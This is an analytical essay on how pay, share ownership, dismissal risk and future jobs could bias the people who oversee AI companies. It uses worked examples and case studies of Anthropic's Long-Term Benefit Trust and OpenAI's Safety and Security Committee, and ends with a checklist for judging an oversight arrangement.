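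Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found larger effects on recruitment. They compared American states that restricted lobbying by former legislators with states that had not yet done so or never did. The laws cut the proportion of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years from 9.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15 per cent, and the fall was steepest among independents and moderates. People with strong political beliefs kept running because money was not their reason for being in politics.

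A long ban might have a similar effect on AI oversight, putting off specialists with open minds about the industry and leaving those who would never work for it, although evaluators differ from legislators and are hired rather than elected. The results for candidates' ability were mixed, and Fisman and colleagues cite Italian research in which restrictions on local officials raised politicians' level of education. They also cite a study in which state limits on the later jobs of officials who issue municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, which suggests that banks had less influence over the officials. In another study they cite, similar limits on electricity regulators had little effect on prices.

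### How wide the ban should be

PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures American bank deposits, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated. Kempf prefers a ban that covers only the organisations an analyst has recently rated, because a broader one would weaken the incentive to do good work. Lucca and colleagues add that regulators already struggle to keep their staff. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest.

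A ban on joining only the companies an evaluator has tested can quickly become broad in AI. An evaluator who has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have few leading developers left to join. Assigning her to one company would keep other jobs open, but might give her a reason to be harsh on that company to impress its rivals. Where findings influence the whole industry, the ban should cover every leading developer. For a junior tester who runs assigned tests and signs nothing, a six-month ban on joining the tested company would probably be enough.

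Brundage and colleagues want a ban on moves in the other direction, from AI companies into audit work, but less evidence supports it. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. A recruit who has sold her shares and stays out of audits of her old team's work may need few further restrictions.

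### Paying people to wait

A two-year ban without pay would mainly exclude people who cannot live on savings. Consider a board of five overseers, each earning $400,000 a year and leaving after four years. On average 1.25 of them leave each year, so paying each one a full salary for two years costs:

**5 ÷ 4 × 2 × $400,000 = $1 million a year**

Paying former overseers adds $1 million a year to the board's salary bill of $2 million. If members served six years, the added cost would fall to about $667,000 a year, because fewer would leave each year. A pooled fund could easily afford either sum. The overseen company should not make the payments itself, since a former overseer would then have a reason to keep quiet for two more years.

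Extending the same terms to a whole institute would cost far more. If 100 testers earned £100,000 each and a quarter left every year, giving each leaver two years' pay would cost £5 million a year, about 8 per cent of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Pay during the wait doesn't make up for everything the overseer gives up. If she could have gone straight to OpenAI on the same salary plus average stock pay, the delay would cost her $3 million in stock. Some good candidates will refuse the post for that reason. Letting her teach, do public research or work for an unrelated business while she waits would keep her skills current and make the ban easier to accept.

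A company or nonprofit may also struggle to impose the ban by contract. California, where much of the industry is based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a lawful job. A legislature could instead put the ban in a licensing law and also prohibit AI companies from hiring recent overseers.

### Job talks, later careers and longer terms

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that American officials must step aside from matters involving a prospective employer while they negotiate for a job. AI overseers should be under a stricter rule that forbids them to negotiate with any company they oversee and requires them to report an approach from one within a few days. This rule would cost almost nothing and would stop the most obvious bargains, but it may not stop overseers from favouring companies they only hope to join. The patent examiners favoured firms in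 places where they might want to work, including firms that never hired them, and many had probably not negotiated with anyone when they made those decisions.

Choosing people near the end of their careers avoids more of the problem, since an overseer who plans to retire afterward won't be looking for another job. But the field is young, and few people in their sixties have tested advanced models. Those who have may own large stakes in AI companies. A panel could include one or two retired engineers, judges or regulators alongside younger specialists.

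A single long term means an overseer spends less of her career close to a job move. It does not remove the pull of a future job at the end of the term, the stage at which the credit analysts' ratings of their future employers became less reliable. A six-year term followed by two paid years away from the industry deals with this better than either measure alone, because even in her final months an industry job is at least two years away.

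| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban on industry jobs | Quick rewards for a lenient finding | Jobs that start after the ban |
| Pay during the ban | The need to find work at once | The higher pay she could earn later |
| Ban on job talks | Explicit bargains | Unspoken hopes |
| Late-career appointment | Most later employment | Consulting, board seats and investments |
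| Single long term | Frequent job searches | The last year or two in the post |
| Review of past work after a move | Bias that leaves traces in the evidence | Generous readings of ambiguous results |

The last remedy comes from credit ratings. Since 2010 American law has required rating agencies to review an analyst's past work when the analyst joins an organisation he or she helped to rate. If an AI evaluator joined a company she had tested, her former employer could have a second team reread the reports from her final year. The prospect of this review might discourage leniency more than the review itself, and evaluators would still be free to change jobs.

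The full combination seems worth its drawbacks for the few people who sign findings. For most other evaluators, a ban on job talks and a review after a move would keep their career options open and still deter the most obvious favours.

### Consulting, grants, investments and access

A company can reward a former overseer without employing her. It could pay her $50,000 for a few days of advice, give her university laboratory a grant, or invest in a business she has started. The bank examiners' rule covers consulting fees, but the grant or the investment could easily fall outside it.

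Investments can be the largest of these rewards. Suppose a former evaluator owns half of a start-up worth $5 million, so her stake is worth $2.5 million. An AI company then pays $2 million for a tenth of the start-up, valuing it at $20 million. Her share falls to 45 per cent but is now worth $9 million on paper, a gain of $6.5 million without any salary. Other investors may also treat the AI company's interest as a recommendation.

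The cooling-off rule should cover anything valuable from an overseen company, including payments through its charitable foundation or investment fund. It should also cover the overseer's spouse and any business she controls. Grants need more care because AI companies fund much academic safety research. Her university could accept a grant during her cooling-off period if independent reviewers chose the project and she had no part in the application or the budget.

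Access is harder to put a price on. Share analysts depend on conversations with a company's managers, and Business Insider described how analysts who publish negative ratings risk losing that access. A former AI overseer who becomes a researcher or commentator may want early use of new models, private briefings or small meetings with the company's leaders. No rule could forbid every such courtesy, and forbidding them all would cut her off from her field. The company could instead publish who receives early access and the criteria for granting it, so that outsiders could see whether its strictest former overseers were missing from the list.

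## Testing a whole arrangement: Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee

Overseers can be well protected against one kind of financial pressure but very exposed to another, so anyone judging an oversight body has to consider its members' pay, job security, existing holdings and later careers together. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are good test cases because each company describes its body as independent.

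Anthropic bases its claim that its trustees are disinterested mainly on ownership. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements designed to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic", and its October *Form S-1* (2026) calls the trustees "financially disinterested". A trustee could fit both descriptions and still receive a generous fee, own shares in a chip supplier or hope for a job at Anthropic.

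### Anthropic's trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed its shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. None of them seems to depend on the AI industry for a living, so losing the seat would probably cost them little unless the fee is very large.

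According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the final prospectus gives trustees one-year terms with no limit on renewals. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. If renewals work the same way, Anthropic cannot remove a trustee by declining to renew her term, which is a valuable protection. But a trustee who falls out with her colleagues could lose her seat within a year without being given a reason.

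Notifying the committee also lets the company object in private. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report, found that the committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies with a single controlling holder. The trust's own power over the board qualifies Anthropic for that exemption.

Staggered five-year terms that nobody could renew would be safer, with one of the five trustees leaving each year.

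The clearest gap concerns later jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When Cuéllar joined the trust, Anthropic said that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic". That may have been accurate, but it did not rule out a later job there. Nothing suggests that the prospect of one affected his work as a trustee, but every later trustee knows that such a move is possible.

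Suppose an executive job at Anthropic would pay a trustee an extra $2 million a year for four years, and opposing management would lower her chance of being offered it by 10 percentage points. Opposing management would then cost her an expected $800,000. That is twice the exposure of the evaluator in the original example, even though the trustee owns no shares.

Grants could also tie the trustees to Anthropic's fortunes. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. The fund is separate from the trust and will donate to philanthropic organisations. Three of the four trustees work for a charity, a think tank and a university, all of which might welcome a donation. A grant to a trustee's employer would not give the trustee a stake in Anthropic. There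 is no sign that the fund has offered one. A simple rule would bar the fund from giving to any organisation that a current or recent trustee leads, or to a trustee's own department at a large university.

### The directors whom the trustees elect

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described an earlier stage, when the number of directors the trust could elect was due to rise gradually. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but they can normally hold back a model only through the directors.

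*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, listed the board in early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It had left its fourth seat empty and so lost its majority. The board had three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

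Liddell and Narasimhan were also the two members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed. Narasimhan has a demanding job elsewhere, so he has little reason to fear losing his seat, but he probably has limited time to question a difficult safety report. A designer should check whether a director's main employer does business with the AI company, because a large discount or contract could matter more to the director than any fee.

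The rule against owning shares applies to the trustees but does not automatically cover the directors they elect. American rules require a prospectus to show what each outside director earned in the last financial year, with cash fees and share awards in separate columns. Trustees are not directors, so a designer would need to look for their fees in the description of the trust or the trust agreement.

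Suppose an outside director received $300,000 of shares a year for four years while the price stayed the same. A 10 per cent fall would then cost her $120,000. The trustees who elected her would lose nothing, but she would be the one voting on whether to delay a launch.

The founders have far more at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but even after doing so, each would lose about $400 million from the same fall.

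It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus explicitly requiring the company to defer to the board on such questions. Without such a requirement, even directors whose pay is perfectly insulated might learn about a launch too late to stop it.

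### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Critics have disagreed about whether stockholders can override the trust, and the answer has changed over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, before the current charter, that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. The charter that loops studied in October gave other shareholders no such power, since converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained a way to dissolve the trust. A separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could elect was not public either. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

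The stock market listing brought in new classes of shares.

| Share class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
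| T | The trust | Elects four directors | No |

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, employees would probably take part through the Class E shares. A designer needs to know what majority is required and what it can do, since reversing one decision is much less serious than replacing the trustees or abolishing the trust. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four board seats carries an extra approval requirement. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats.

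Employees' Class E shares pay them nothing, but most employees also own ordinary shares. A safety decision that cut the share price to 10 per cent below the offer price would cost staff about $23 billion in total, or $4.4 million each on average. The people who could help overrule the trust would therefore be among those who lost the most from its strictest decisions.

The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct a trust that had become careless or captured. Requiring employees to agree makes an override harder than if the founders could act alone, and many employees joined because they care about safety. But the rule would be less open to abuse if an override took effect only after 90 days and the company had to publish the trustees' objections during that time. The company should also have to keep a disputed model off the market until the 90 days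 are over, or the delay would achieve little.

The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The trust could therefore become much more powerful as founders leave, which would make it even more important who appoints the trustees.

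### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over individual models. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. In a memorandum signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, OpenAI gave the committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

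When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members, according to OpenAI (2024). He left the committee that September. The present committee is clearly stronger. The memorandum also gives a public official a reason to act if OpenAI ignores it.

The order of decisions still favours a launch. Altman can approve a model, and the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so a member who is unsure about the evidence can avoid a fight by doing nothing. If the most capable models instead needed the committee's written consent, that member would have to put her name to the release, and doing nothing would delay it. This change would make inaction less comfortable without affecting anyone's pay.

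The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and can appoint or remove all its directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of OpenAI, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The memorandum required OpenAI to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

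A director who sits on the boards of both the charity and the company learns about the company's plans early and can raise a concern before engineers have finished a model. But the same person is responsible for both the charity's mission and the company's success. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

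The overlap could also make committee members easier to remove. If the Foundation's bylaws let a majority of its board remove them, the nine directors on both boards could easily outvote Kolter and Christiano. The bylaws might instead protect members with fixed terms or require an outsider's consent to remove them. The committee's power to halt releases is much weaker if directors who also sit on the company's board can replace anyone who tries to use it.

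### What OpenAI's committee members earn and own

OpenAI's *Form 990*, the nonprofit's tax return for 2024, reports total pay of $14,076. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, which tabulates the return, shows $12,933 going to the secretary and treasurer. It lists directors such as Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman at five hours each, with no pay shown.

The directors may still have been paid, because the nonprofit's pay bill leaves out anything the company paid them. A designer should check the tax form's separate column for pay from related organisations. The return covers a year before the restructuring of October 2025, so a designer should also ask for the 2025 return. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), and a public prospectus would have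 to disclose what the company's directors earn.

The 2024 return lists eight of the nonprofit's nine directors at the time as independent. Tax rules define independence mainly by pay and certain transactions, so a director can qualify while owning shares in a supplier. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally own equity in Cerebras, an AI chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. D'Angelo was one of the committee's first members. The website also notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

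The website campaigns for stricter control of OpenAI, so a careful reader would check its account against the court records. But a supplier's dependence on such a large contract shows why a ban covering only OpenAI shares would be too narrow.

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and may have kept equity, but neither the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment nor his own statement mentions his holdings or pay. He also advises CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's work from his connection to OpenAI, but it also deprives CAISI of one of its most experienced evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell from this recusal whether he would step aside from any of the OpenAI committee's decisions.

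In his statement, Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control of AI at 15 per cent over three years. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to be strict, whatever he owns. Whoever designs the arrangement still needs the list of members' holdings, because the next member may see much less danger.

The Foundation itself held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. A year earlier, the Foundation had about $14 million on hand. A 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the value of the equity alone by about $14 billion, more than 300 times the $41 million the Foundation gave in grants in 2025.

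The directors would not lose that money themselves, but they would have less to spend on causes such as medical research. Even someone who could not be bribed might hesitate to take $14 billion away from sick people because of an ambiguous test. The Foundation also gains further ownership if the company reaches a valuation milestone (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Like a new option, this may reward a rise in value more than it punishes a fall. The Foundation could reduce the pressure by gradually selling part of its stake and putting the proceeds into unrelated investments, but it would have to keep enough voting power to control the company.

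### The November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he returned to the job, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The independent directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and OpenAI had said they owned none of its equity, but they could not make the dismissal last.

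The pressure came from people with much more money at stake. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Staff had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares, and thought the crisis had cut the chance of a sale from 100% to 50%, would have faced an expected loss of $1 million. Other investors also wanted Altman back.

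Employees also had motives other than money. Many admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, and others may have felt pressure to sign the letter. An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. We can therefore infer little from the episode about how employees would react to a well-explained delay of a dangerous model, but it is strong evidence that directors can be forced to back down when the company cannot function without the people who oppose them.

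Paying the directors differently would not have helped, because the wealth at risk belonged to other people. The same pressure could be greater at Anthropic. Its employees have far more money in its shares than OpenAI's employees had in theirs in 2023, and they may have a formal vote against the trust. But Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so staff depend less on a single sale and can move some of their wealth elsewhere as the limits on selling expire.

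A company's bills can also put pressure on its directors. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing, fell due in the year from the end of September 2026. A director might reasonably fear that delaying a launch for long would leave the company unable to pay. But Anthropic's listing and a private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, enough to cover that year's commitments even without revenue. A large cash reserve gives directors some freedom to refuse a launch, as long as the company does not immediately commit the money to more computing.

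Some of Anthropic's creditors are also its shareholders. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of it, and both supply it with computing. Their shares normally carry no vote, but suppliers' contracts can set conditions for financing or specify what happens if Anthropic misses a payment. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A designer should still ask whether delaying a model could trigger any of these terms.

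Directors can prepare for a staff revolt before they make an unpopular decision. They can publish in advance which test results would delay a launch, so that employees know the rule before they know whom it will hurt. They can start with the smallest step that deals with the danger, such as holding back one model, because staff are more likely to accept that than the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive. In an emergency they may have to act without much explanation, but they should explain their reasons to staff as soon as they safely can.

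### The evaluator after three safeguards

The hypothetical evaluator began with $400,000 of exposure. Suppose she sells all her shares. The company then agrees not to dismiss her without an outsider's consent, which cuts the added chance of dismissal from 15 percentage points to 3. Finally, a cooling-off rule halves the expected loss from the future job.

| Safeguards in place | Shares | Dismissal | Future job | Exposure |
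|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Sale of shares | $0 | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| Sale and outside consent | $0 | $24,000 | $100,000 | $124,000 |
| Sale, outside consent and cooling-off rule | $0 | $24,000 | $50,000 | $74,000 |

The three safeguards remove about four-fifths of her exposure, leaving $74,000, which is less than ten weeks of her $400,000 salary. An Anthropic trustee's position resembles the one in the second row. The rule against owning shares removes the first kind of loss but doesn't affect the other two.

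The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If the outsider usually sided with the company, the added chance of dismissal might fall only to 9 percentage points, leaving an expected loss of $72,000. If the evaluator could wait out the cooling-off period and then hold the same job for just as long, that rule would barely reduce her exposure, which would be $172,000, more than twice the figure in the table.

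The measures also differ in cost. Selling $1.8 million of shares removes $180,000 of exposure but, based on the earlier tax example, might cost her about $113,000 because she would pay tax sooner. The consent rule removes $96,000 of exposure and costs the company little beyond an arbitrator's fees. The cooling-off rule removes only $50,000, and paying her full salary for two years would cost $800,000. A designer with a small budget should therefore start with the consent rule. The cooling-off rule is better value for someone with more to gain from a later job, such as the trustee who might become an executive.

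The calculation also covers only the evaluator. If she recommends a delay and a co-founder of Anthropic makes the final decision, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost that co-founder about $2 billion, roughly 27,000 times her remaining exposure. The company could reduce this imbalance by also requiring the consent of people as well insulated as she is.

### Checklist for judging an arrangement

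A designer can use this list for one overseer or a whole body of them. A company that refuses to provide a document should say who made that decision and why.

| Question | Documents to request | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Contracts, funding agreements and renewal terms | The overseen company chooses the overseer or supplies most of its income |
| How much? | Fees and salaries from every related organisation, with comparable outside pay | Managers can give or withhold raises |
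| In what form? | Share awards, option grants and bonus plans | Pay rises with the share price, revenue or on-time launches |
| Who can end the job? | Bylaws, trust agreement and employment contract | One-year terms, vague grounds for dismissal or no outside consent |
| What do members own? | Yearly signed declarations covering spouses, rivals and suppliers | A general statement such as "no financial stake", with no definition |
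| Where may they work next? | Cooling-off rules and a list of former members' later jobs, consulting and grants | Former members join the company with no waiting period |
| Who holds deferred pay? | Escrow or trust agreement, with the grounds for forfeiture | The company both holds the money and judges misconduct |
| When do members step aside? | A dated record of recusals and the rules for replacements | No recorded recusals despite obvious conflicts, or too few members left to decide |
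| Can they stop a launch? | The release procedure and minutes of past decisions | Silence counts as approval, or nobody can say who decides |
| Who can overrule them? | Company charter, voting agreements and override thresholds | People with large shareholdings can reverse a decision quickly and in private |
| Can they do the work? | Budget, staff list and record of refused requests for information | Part-time members rely entirely on managers' summaries |
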